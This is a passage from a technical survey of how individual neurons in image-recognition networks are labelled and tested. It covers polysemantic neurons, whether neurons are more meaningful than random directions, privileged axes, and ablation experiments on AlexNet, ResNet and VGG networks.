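which is higher than the old one whenever i / (s − i) is greater than I / U. The average score for a single concept was 0.059. At that level, a new concept improves the formula if the mask covers only about 6 percent of it. A formula can therefore include concepts that the neuron mostly ignores. Even with ten concepts the average score was just 0.099, which left much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. Noisy activations might be one reason, and concepts missing from Broden another.

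For this reason Mu and Andreas looked at the formulas and images themselves. Of 128 randomly chosen neurons, they judged 40 (31 percent) to be polysemantic because they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. They divided the remaining 88 into three groups:

- 50 neurons detected something that both the images and the words had in common, such as towers or bathrooms.
- 28 neurons had a common visual property that the words did not express. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belongs to a detector of vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.
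- 10 neurons detected a special case of a concept, such as water that is not blue.

Someone who read only the labels might have counted the second group as polysemantic too, which would have raised the polysemantic share from 31 to 53 percent. The share depends heavily on whether the judge notices a visual property that the vocabulary has no word for.

Mu and Andreas also showed that a neuron's extra meanings can affect the network's decisions. One neuron that contributed strongly to the output "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's output changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The same edit did not work on the other networks they tried, so this mixture of meanings was probably specific to the first network. By contrast, many networks misclassified a swimming hole as a grotto when Mu and Andreas turned its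 water blue, which suggests a bias in the networks' shared training photographs.

### Below the top half percent

Mu and Andreas used the same threshold as Bau and colleagues, so their formulas describe only the strongest 0.5 percent of a neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to all activations above zero. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm and searched for a separate formula for each range. A shortcut that estimates a formula's score in advance made this practical by cutting the number of formulas that needed a full calculation from about 40,000 to about 130 per search.

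For some neurons, the five formulas describe increasingly specific versions of the same thing. Neuron 455 of ResNet-18 recognizes streets throughout, in more and more specific settings as its activation rises. Neuron 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons from the same type of network and judged about 85 percent to be polysemantic (they write "polysemic"). The two studies differed in several ways:

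| | Mu and Andreas | La Rosa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations examined | strongest 0.5 percent | all above zero, in five ranges |
| Labels per neuron | one formula of up to ten concepts | five formulas of three concepts |
| When a neuron is polysemantic | some concepts in its formula are unrelated | the labels are not all related, within and across ranges |
| Share of 128 neurons | 31 percent | about 85 percent |

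The stricter rule could account for most of the gap. If each of the five ranges independently had a 31 percent chance of containing unrelated concepts, 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, of neurons would have at least one such range. This is only an illustration, because the ranges of one neuron are not independent and their labels must also match each other. But the figures can differ this much even if the lower ranges are no more mixed than the top one.

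Weak activations are also harder to interpret. In the lowest range, 93 percent of the neurons had labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the search also returned for untrained networks. La Rosa and colleagues called such ranges unspecialized. These labels cannot automatically have counted as unrelated meanings. If they had, at most about 7 percent of the neurons could have passed, but about 15 percent did. Lower activations also often fell on the area around an object that the higher ones marked. A windmill detector might get the label "sky" in a lower range simply because its response fades gradually around the windmill.

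Researchers cannot ignore the lower ranges, however, because La Rosa and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the network used several ranges of activation in its decisions. They also warned that their judgements were subjective and that the percentages were only an indication. About a third of the neurons in this layer of ResNet-18 have mixed triggers in their highest range of activation, and many more have labels in lower ranges that someone could call unrelated. The number that count as polysemantic depends on how weak a response researchers include.

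### Newer labels, and the second meaning

More recent methods replace Broden with models that connect images and language. This removes the fixed list of annotated concepts, but many of the methods still aim for one label per neuron. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, select the subset of a neuron's top images that are most similar to each other, so that a single concept is likely to emerge. They then show these images to GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. They filtered the images partly because GPT-4V tended to refuse when there was no obvious common concept. If the top images show cats and cars, this filter may discard the cars.

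The test of a label is stricter than the search for one. For a neuron labelled "golden retriever", a language model lists related concepts, such as other dog breeds, and an image generator draws examples of each. The score is the probability that an image of a golden retriever activates the neuron more than an image of one of the related concepts. This can show that a label is too broad or too narrow, but it would not reveal that the neuron also responds to cars, because the test includes only related concepts.

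*From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels neurons in vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, a 2023 method that uses a model of image-text similarity to find the best match for each neuron in a list of words. The paper analyses only neurons whose match is close enough, which makes the remaining labels more trustworthy. But this filter may also exclude many polysemantic neurons, so the results describe only the neurons that are easy to label.

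In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) caption each of a neuron's top images and have a language model summarize what the captions have in common, producing five candidate labels. An image generator draws ten pictures for each label. The method usually selects the label whose pictures activate the neuron most, although similarity to the original images also counts. For a polysemantic neuron, the captions may share only something too general to be a useful label, such as "patterned items". Bai and colleagues therefore offer a version that keeps several candidates if they are not too similar. For one neuron, it returned polka dots and metal textures as separate labels.

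Human raters gave the single labels for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect and 3.14 for network dissection. But the raters saw only the ten images that activated each neuron most. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across a whole dataset. This measure also covers weaker activations and images that show the concept but leave the neuron inactive. Crowd workers marked the concept in 90 carefully chosen images for each label, for 100 neurons in each of two networks.

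The methods ranked differently on this measure. Bai and colleagues' method, now using a different language model, had an average correlation of 0.12, below CLIP-Dissect's 0.16. The best method reached 0.19, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation in activation. Workers' mistakes probably lowered all these figures, and a label that is either present or absent cannot capture degrees of activation, but even the best single labels leave most of a neuron's behaviour undescribed.

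The winning method, Linear Explanations, can also combine several concepts with different weights, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". In an automated version of the test on ResNet-50, one variant scored 0.18 with a single concept and 0.29 with an average of about four. Weights let a label show that a neuron responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars. Formulas made of Broden concepts helped much less, scoring 0.14 compared with 0.12 for ordinary dissection labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think that Broden lacks the animal species needed to describe neurons in the later layers of these networks, and that it might do better on lower layers or on networks trained to recognize places.

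Researchers can also find the polysemantic neurons first and study them in more detail afterwards. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes a score for ranking these neurons, so that researchers can reserve the more laborious analysis of inputs for the most promising ones.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a label in a loop. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation becomes the concept's score. The language model then receives the scores so far and proposes another concept. For one neuron, the search started from "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the winning label for a quarter of the neurons came from the language model's proposals rather than the initial vocabulary.

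In the networks that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, a picture of the highest-scoring concept activated the neuron more than a control image about 95 percent of the time. A neuron can reach that figure and still respond to a second concept. If one control image in a thousand shows a car, a neuron that prefers cars to cats loses only a tenth of a percentage point on "cat". The search can also miss "car", because it bases each new proposal on concepts that have already scored well. The researchers acknowledge that it may explore only one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings. However, the search keeps the scores of all the concepts it tried, and using several of them as labels improved the results.

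## Are single neurons more meaningful than random directions?

Researchers who label single neurons assume that a neuron is more meaningful than a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of neurons. In 2013, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that random directions look just as meaningful as neurons, but in 2017 "Network Dissection" found that neurons are more meaningful.

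### Rows of similar images

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) is best known for adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of changes too small to see. The paper also compared single neurons with random directions, each a mixture of a layer's neurons with random weights. Researchers usually interpret a neuron by finding the images that activate it most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions, searching only images that the network had not seen in training.

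They started with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The images that activated one neuron most strongly were zeros, fives and sixes, all with a round lower stroke. For one random direction, they were twos with a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. The researchers concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning seems to lie in the space as a whole. They compared this to word vectors, which represent words as points in a space. Directions in that space correspond to relations between words, but the individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything because rotating the whole space doesn't affect those relations.

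The evidence consisted of rows of images that Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye. They gave no score, used no independent raters and did not report how many directions failed to produce a coherent row. Two of their eight captions for MNIST, one for a neuron and one for a random direction, contain an "or", as in "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". A caption this flexible can fit many rows of digits. MNIST also has only ten kinds of image, so a row of ten images can easily look uniform. The researchers noted that such an analysis does not explain how a layer behaves on the rest of its inputs.

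### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues treated the 2013 result as the default hypothesis and tested it by rotating a layer's axes. If most directions are interpretable, rotation should change which concepts the axes detect but not how many. If interpretable directions are rare and training has aligned the neurons with them, rotation should reduce the number of concepts detected.

A layer with two neurons shows what a rotation does. Suppose that a₁ is the activation of a dog neuron and a₂ that of a car neuron. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new activations:

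b₁ = (a₁ + a₂) / √2

b₂ = (a₂ − a₁) / √2

| Photograph | a₁ (dog) | a₂ (car) | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Car | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Dog and car | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The b₁ axis responds equally to dogs and cars, so a neuron that behaved like it would count as polysemantic. The b₂ axis is positive for cars and negative for dogs, so it cannot distinguish a photograph with both from one with neither. Together, the two axes contain all the information in the original neurons, since a₁ = (b₁ − b₂) / √2 and a₂ = (b₁ + b₂) / √2. The layer still represents two concepts in two dimensions, with their directions at right angles, so mixed responses alone do not show that a layer has more features than dimensions.

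Bau and colleagues did the same with the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. They chose a random rotation, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 neurons. The squared weights in each mixture add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. They then used network dissection to score the new axes by their overlap with annotated concepts, as they had scored the neurons. The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations had a smaller effect, which grew with the amount of rotation.

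Rotating a layer's output loses no information. Let f(x) be the layer's output and g the rest of the network, so that the network's answer is g(f(x)). If a network receives the rotated output Qf(x) instead, it can apply the reverse rotation Qᵀ and then g, which gives the same answer on every image.

That argument relies on someone building the reverse rotation into the network, so Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use a rotated layer. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3 percent and retrained the fully connected layers above them from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9 percent without a rotation and to 51.7 percent with one. This makes sense because each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, and its weights can include the reverse rotation.

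They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and the other on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. Both lost many detectors. The places network lost more, but it also started with more.

The count misses axes that repeat another axis's label or detect something not in Broden, as in the experiment with wider layers, so the figure does not mean that 80 percent of the rotated axes were meaningless. But such a large and repeatable drop would be hard to explain if random directions were generally as interpretable as neurons.

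### Coherent at the top, mixed below

*Feature Visualization*, published later in 2017, reported experience broadly consistent with both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. It gives no figures for either rate, and the random directions it shows were hand-picked for interpretability.

The two results are easier to reconcile because they concern different parts of a direction's range of activations. Szegedy and colleagues looked at roughly the ten strongest images. Dissection uses the strongest half percent of activations across the dataset and also penalizes a direction for missing examples of its concept. Zhou and colleagues found cases where this difference matters. In one, the strongest images for a mixture of neurons produced by a rotation consistently showed heads, but the mixture overlapped with heads less well over the whole dataset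 than the best single neuron did.

A random mixture of neurons can have coherent top images because of a single neuron, yet be a poor detector of what those images show. Suppose, for example, that each of 256 neurons usually varies by about 1 unit, but one of them reaches 100 on a few photographs of dogs. A random mixture gives this neuron a weight of perhaps 1/16, so it adds about 6 units to the mixture on those photographs. The other 255 neurons together usually vary the mixture by only about 1 unit, so the dog photographs will be among its strongest images. But on a photograph where the dog neuron reaches only 10, it adds about 0.6 units, which is too little to stand out from the variation caused by the other neurons.

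This reconciliation has not ended the dispute. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on methods for finding concept directions, still cites the 2013 result as a challenge to the idea that neurons are special. But the 2013 experiment measured so little that it is better evidence that a few top images are a weak test than that neurons and random directions are equivalent.

### Why neurons can be special

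If a network only took weighted sums, there would be no reason for its neurons to line up with anything meaningful, because each layer could undo any rotation of the layer before. The ReLU changes this because it sets each neuron's negative values to zero separately. In the two-neuron example, suppose the rotation happens before the ReLU. A dog then gives (7.1, −7.1), which the ReLU turns into (7.1, 0). A dog that excites the original neuron twice as strongly gives (14.1, 0), the same as a photograph with both a dog and a car, so the next layer's input no longer shows whether there is a car. With the original axes, the ReLU would have changed nothing, since none of the values was negative.

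A set of axes that the architecture makes special in this way is called a privileged basis. A trained network does not necessarily use its privileged basis, so *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) offers a test of whether the network's activations cluster around the privileged directions.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that two networks must have matching axes under certain conditions. The theorem assumes that, in each of two adjacent layers, a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's values before the ReLU into the other's. Each neuron then corresponds to a single neuron in the other network, apart from a change of scale, provided that its value crosses zero on some of the task's inputs and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The proof relies on the kink in the ReLU's graph at zero. A linear map can stretch or tilt a graph, but it cannot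 remove a kink or move it to a different input, so the kinks of the two networks have to coincide.

The share of neurons that match is at least

m / d

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that architecture can solve the task. A harder task raises m and so forces more of the axes to match. The theorem applies best to networks with few neurons to spare, and it says nothing about whether the matching neurons make sense to people.

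In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's axes affect its performance. They trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. In every layer tested, the networks that matched the reference classified images more accurately, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, the measure of alignment also reflects how the whole population of neurons represents the images, so the networks that avoided the reference may have had worse information as well as different axes.

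The ReLU may also help explain why some neurons are easier to interpret than others. On some images it sets most of a layer's activations to zero, and a neuron that remains active has to represent the image almost alone. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, predicted that neurons often active alone would be more interpretable. Consistent with this, when a neuron's activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer's, the images that activated it most strongly were less similar to each other.

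Researchers disagree about whether the nonlinearity is the whole explanation. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) attributes axis-aligned features, and even grandmother neurons, to activation functions that treat some directions differently from others. If so, these features result from a design choice rather than from deep learning itself. But Robinson (2025) found that specialized neurons resembling those in the brain can emerge in layers with no nonlinear function at their output.

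Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations during training to a standard mean and spread, may also weaken the alignment. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, accuracy rose from about 50.0 to 50.5 percent, but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suspected that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training, with much the same effect as their artificial rotation. They did not test this, and batch normalization does not itself mix neurons. ResNet-152, which uses it throughout, had more unique detectors than any other architecture they compared, although it is also much deeper than AlexNet and has a far wider final layer.

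### The same axes in other networks and in brains

Dissection can only recognize concepts that someone has annotated. Another way to test whether axes are arbitrary is to check whether they recur in separately trained networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares two hypotheses. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, networks may learn the same representation space but with randomly rotated axes. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, individual neurons also come to respond alike. The results favour convergence. Neurons in vision networks with different architectures and training data matched each other better than chance, and rotating the axes made the match worse.

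The match is far from perfect, and the evidence is mixed. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that separately trained networks can appear to differ only in the order of their neurons when researchers test how well their weights blend. The resemblance disappears when researchers compare individual neurons, and the paper cites this as a reason to doubt that the basis is privileged.

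Neuroscientists face the same question because many of their standard methods for comparing populations of neurons ignore the axes. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that axes were consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. These axes also had practical advantages over rotated ones, such as requiring fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

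Evidence from mice also suggests that the brain's code keeps total neural activity low. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (2022) compared recordings from the visual cortex with rotated versions that preserved the similarity between responses to any two stimuli. Simple decoders can learn equally well from either version. But a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so a rotated code may need higher baseline activity to keep every rate above zero. The real code needed less total activity than the rotated ones, and its neurons were more selective.

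de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, added a useful comparison to the rotation test. They took 12 language models and matched each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in another, using some sentences for the matching and others to measure the correlation. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. They then searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did much better than the original axes. The models' neurons were therefore better than random directions but far from the best available.

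These measurements come from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The stream has no nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately, so something else must favour the axes, as in Robinson's experiment. In a separate comparison of models with different random starting points, the advantage over rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significant, and 0.014 at the end of training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately.

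They also cite a 2026 study by Khosla and colleagues in which the original axes of vision networks and sensory brain areas came much closer to the best rotation. Neurons in vision networks therefore seem to be a better starting point for explanation than those in the residual stream of language models. But as de Varda and colleagues point out, a privileged axis only has to carry more of the relevant information than a random direction, so it need not be monosemantic.

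### Directions that score higher than neurons

If neurons are more meaningful than random directions but not the most meaningful ones, researchers can look for better directions, for example with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, each at right angles to the others, but these directions aren't necessarily meaningful. Suppose that the dog and car neurons of the earlier example vary equally and that their activations are correlated, even weakly. The principal components are then the mixed axes b₁ and b₂, so PCA would replace two clean neurons with two polysemantic directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* criticizes PCA because variance misses much of what matters and because real features often overlap instead of lying at right angles.

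*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared PCA with three alternatives on a set of artificial edge filters that differed in angle, frequency and phase (whether an edge runs from dark to light or light to dark). Only independent component analysis (ICA) recovered all three properties. PCA missed the angle, and the other two methods recovered none. ICA looks for statistically independent directions and does not require them to be at right angles. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, ICA found all seven properties the researchers expected from earlier studies of single neurons, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. The researchers identified these properties by eye, knowing what they hoped to find, and acknowledged the risk of confirmation bias. They did not measure whether the directions were easier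 to interpret than the neurons.

Klindt and colleagues found directions whose top images were more alike than those of single neurons. They studied a layer of 256 neurons early in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They scored each neuron or direction by the similarity of the five images that activated it most, as rated by a separate image network. Directions from K-means clustering, which groups images with similar activations and uses each group's average as a direction, scored higher than the neurons. They also scored higher than directions from PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorization, which builds activations only from positive parts. A sparse autoencoder, which learns a set of directions of which only a few are active at a time, also beat the neurons but not K-means.

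The cluster directions were also easier to predict than neurons in an automated version of the human prediction tests, even with less extreme images. The advantage was largest when similarity was based on colour and smaller when it was based on object class.

Part of this advantage may be built into the method, because k-means groups images that the network represents similarly, and the score is higher for directions whose top images look alike. The score matched human choices only moderately, and mainly in early layers, which is why Klindt and colleagues restricted their main analysis to one early layer. Clusters also scored higher than neurons in an untrained network, so some of the gap must come from the images and the architecture. Training still mattered, since colour predicted the untrained network's responses well, while object class was a better predictor of the trained network's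 responses.

In another experiment, they added the standardized activations of every pair of neurons, which gives the 45-degree axis b₁ from the two-neuron example. Most sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, but a good fraction scored higher. The neurons that were already easy to interpret gained the least from being combined. This fits the 2017 reconciliation. A typical mixture is worse than a good neuron, but some mixtures are better than either neuron in them.

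The brain data gave similar results. An earlier study had concluded that single neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain represent separate, interpretable properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues reanalysed its recordings of 159 neurons and found that clusters matched such properties even better than the neurons did. In brain scans of eight people, clusters also transferred from one person to another better than individual voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures. But a voxel averages over many neurons, so the scans cannot show whether clusters would transfer better than single neurons.

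## Does one neuron carry a concept by itself?

A neuron can be more meaningful than a random direction and still carry only part of a concept. Researchers have tested how much of a concept a neuron carries in two ways. They train a simple classifier on the activations of one neuron or of many and measure how well it recognizes the concept. They also remove neurons, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measure what the network then gets wrong.

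These tests can give different answers because reading out measures what information a layer contains, while removal measures how much the rest of the network, with its existing weights, depends on particular neurons. Suppose that ten neurons all respond to snow, and that a later neuron for ski resorts adds them up as v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + ⋯ + v₁₀a₁₀. If v₁ is large and the other weights are close to zero, a new classifier can read snow from any of the ten, but only removing the first changes the score much. If the weights are all equal, removing any one neuron lowers the score by about a tenth, and the photograph will probably keep its label, even though each neuron is a good snow detector.

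### Reading a concept from one neuron or from many

Agrawal and colleagues found that recognizing most object classes takes 30 to 40 of the neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer. They trained a linear classifier for each class on the whole layer, ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top few. The number of neurons needed varied widely between classes. For "person", one neuron was enough to reach half of the full performance, and 15 were enough to reach 90 percent. For "sofa", reaching the same levels took 25 and 100 neurons.

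Neurons in a middle layer may detect parts such as wheels and heads rather than whole objects. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested 105 such parts on an AlexNet trained to locate objects. They made the test easier by cropping the images to the object and using a learned correction to turn the large square region that a neuron responds to into a box that fitted the part. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates, to search for the set of neurons that best detected each part.

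They scored detectors by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more instances of a part and raises fewer false alarms. In the fifth layer, the best single neuron averaged 19 percent, and the best combination, which used about 19 neurons, averaged 24 percent. Even with combinations, only 34 of the 105 parts passed 30 percent. But for a person's head, the best single neuron scored 58 percent and no combination improved on it.

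Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also had two annotators look at the ten images of each object class that most activated each neuron. For a given class, only 7 percent of the neurons on average responded systematically to a part of the object, and most responded to nothing the annotators could identify. One neuron responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. It could be polysemantic, or it could detect a property the three share that people do not notice.

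Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended the comparison to hundreds of concepts from Broden, the annotated photographs used for network dissection. Like dissection, their method marks the positions where each neuron's activation is in its top half percent. It then learns one weight per neuron for each concept and predicts the concept's region in an image as

M(x) = σ( Σ w_k · [a_k(x) > T_k] )

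where a_k(x) is neuron k's activation at a position, T_k is its threshold, and the square bracket is 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and positions above ½ count as the concept. This task is called segmentation. A second version, classification, averages each neuron's activations over the image and predicts only whether the concept is present. In both tasks, Fong and Vedaldi compared the combination with the best single neuron on images held out from training.

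| Layer of AlexNet | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron. A single neuron is itself a combination with one nonzero weight, so in principle the combination should never do worse. When it did, the concept usually had few training examples or covered less than 1 percent of the image. Such small concepts are especially hard to learn from the coarse grids of the later layers. The fall from 91.6 to 75.7 percent is therefore poor evidence that concepts get their own neurons in deeper layers.

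On average, combinations of neurons scored roughly two to four times as high as single neurons in networks trained on labelled photographs, and five to six times as high in networks trained without labels.

The number of neurons a concept needed depended on the task and the kind of concept. In the fifth layer, segmentation worked best with the top 8 neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, scenes came close to their best performance with about 15 neurons, and most other categories levelled off by 50. Segmentation of materials and parts got worse with more neurons. Extra neurons cannot remove information, so this probably happened because the weights became harder to learn. These figures measure how many neurons a classifier can use well, which may be fewer than the number that carry information about the concept.

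The combinations used neurons that were also informative on their own. For about 80 percent of concepts from the third layer onwards, neurons that segmented a concept better by themselves tended to get larger positive weights. Each concept's weights also form a direction in activation space, so researchers can compare concepts by the angles between their directions. The nearest concept to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine of 0.81 (1 would mean the same direction). Arithmetic with these directions gave weaker results. "Grass" minus "green" plus "blue" came closest to "sky", but with a cosine of only 0.17.

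### One neuron for many concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often the same neuron was best for several concepts. In the first layer, about 15 percent of the neurons were best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were best for at least 30 in classification. Some sharing is unavoidable, since the segmentation task had 10.7 concepts for every neuron in that layer. But the concepts were also divided unevenly, and in most layers many neurons were not best for any concept.

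A neuron that responds to several categories is not necessarily polysemantic. Neuron 66 of the fifth layer, for example, responds to sheep, horses and cows, but seems to detect a single feature, the torso of a grazing animal.

*Net2Vec* supports its case with a counting argument. A layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene, so the network must represent at least some concepts with combinations of channels. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 channels, while Fong and Vedaldi tested 1,189 concepts.

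If the network does represent that many concepts, the argument rules out a separate neuron for each one. It does not show that any neuron has unrelated meanings, because a concept can be represented by a combination of neurons that have one meaning each, like the floppy-ear, snout and fur neurons in the earlier labrador example. It also does not show that the layer represents more independent features than it has dimensions, which is the geometric claim later made in the theory of superposition.

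Showing only the top-activating images can make a single neuron seem to capture a concept more completely than it does. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single neuron for "dog" marked no part of the dog in many photographs, often because none of its activations there exceeded the threshold. They therefore proposed showing examples from the whole range of scores. They sorted the images with some overlap by how well the predicted region matched the concept and took one from each tenth of the range. For dogs and airplanes, the combination of neurons marked a sensible region in most of these images, even near the bottom, while the single neuron did so only in the higher tenths.

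All these experiments share the limitation that a classifier trained on a layer may use information that the network's later layers ignore. Researchers have to intervene in the network to find out what it depends on.

### Removing selective neurons

In an early removal test, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set one fifth-layer neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's score for the correct class fell. On average, 9 of the 256 neurons had a clear effect on a given class. The average score was 69.2 with all neurons intact. It fell by 48.6 points when they removed the important neurons together and by 28.8 when they removed all the others. About 40 percent of the important neurons responded to a recognizable part, compared with 7 percent of all neurons. For most classes, Agrawal and colleagues had needed more than three times as many neurons to identify the class from the same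 layer of a similar network, so many neurons can help identify a class even when its score depends mainly on a few.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about neurons that respond mainly to one class. They measured a neuron's class selectivity as

s = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest its average over all other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. They then set each neuron to zero and recorded the increase in the network's error.

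In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons again did no more damage than removing others.

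Morcos and colleagues also found that, as neurons were removed, networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. The researchers suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network, and that studying them, or generating the images that excite them most, could be misleading.

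However, class selectivity is a poor guide to whether a neuron has one meaning. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. A neuron that responded equally to all the animals and to no vehicles would be a perfect animal detector, but its selectivity index would be only 0.29. A neuron that responded equally to cats and cars and to nothing else would score 0.80. Morcos and colleagues repeated their tests with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes, and got similar results. But they pointed out that they had not measured selectivity for features, so their findings might not apply to neurons that detect, say, fur or wheels.

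A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed single neurons from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and recorded how much accuracy fell for each class. One neuron in an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Without it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

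The two results are compatible because a large loss in one class barely changes an average over hundreds of classes. Removing a neuron for waterfalls lowered the score for the "waterfall" class by 50 points. Averaged over 365 classes, that is a loss of 0.14 points. For more than half of the neurons in the fifth layer, removing the neuron lowered the score for at least one class by more than 10 points.

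The largest of 365 changes will look substantial partly by chance, so removing a neuron should be compared with removing a random direction. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, removed one of the new axes, and rotated the layer back. The worst-hit class typically lost less accuracy than when they removed a real neuron, which supports the earlier evidence that a layer's original axes are special.

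Removing a more selective neuron reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it did more damage to the class that suffered most. A simple classifier could often predict that class from the neuron's dissection scores, which measure its overlap with each Broden concept. It picked the right class out of 365 in 39 percent of cases, in networks it had not been trained on. This is strong evidence that labels are related to a neuron's role, although most of the predictions were wrong.

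Training partly determines how much a network depends on single neurons. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet while randomly switching off half of the fifth layer's neurons at each step, a technique called dropout. Removing any one neuron from this layer then reduced accuracy on individual classes much less. The layer also had far fewer neurons that dissection could label, and the network's overall accuracy was 2 percent lower.

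### Twenty neurons for a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of neurons from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the neurons by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images, then removed groups and measured the effect on other images. They did not retrain the network.

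The four most important neurons for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The second column below shows accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other places, where guessing would give 50 percent. The third shows accuracy at choosing among all 365 classes.

| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
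| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0 percent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. No single neuron carries "ski resort", but a small group nearly does, and the most important neurons in that group have labels that make sense for a ski resort.

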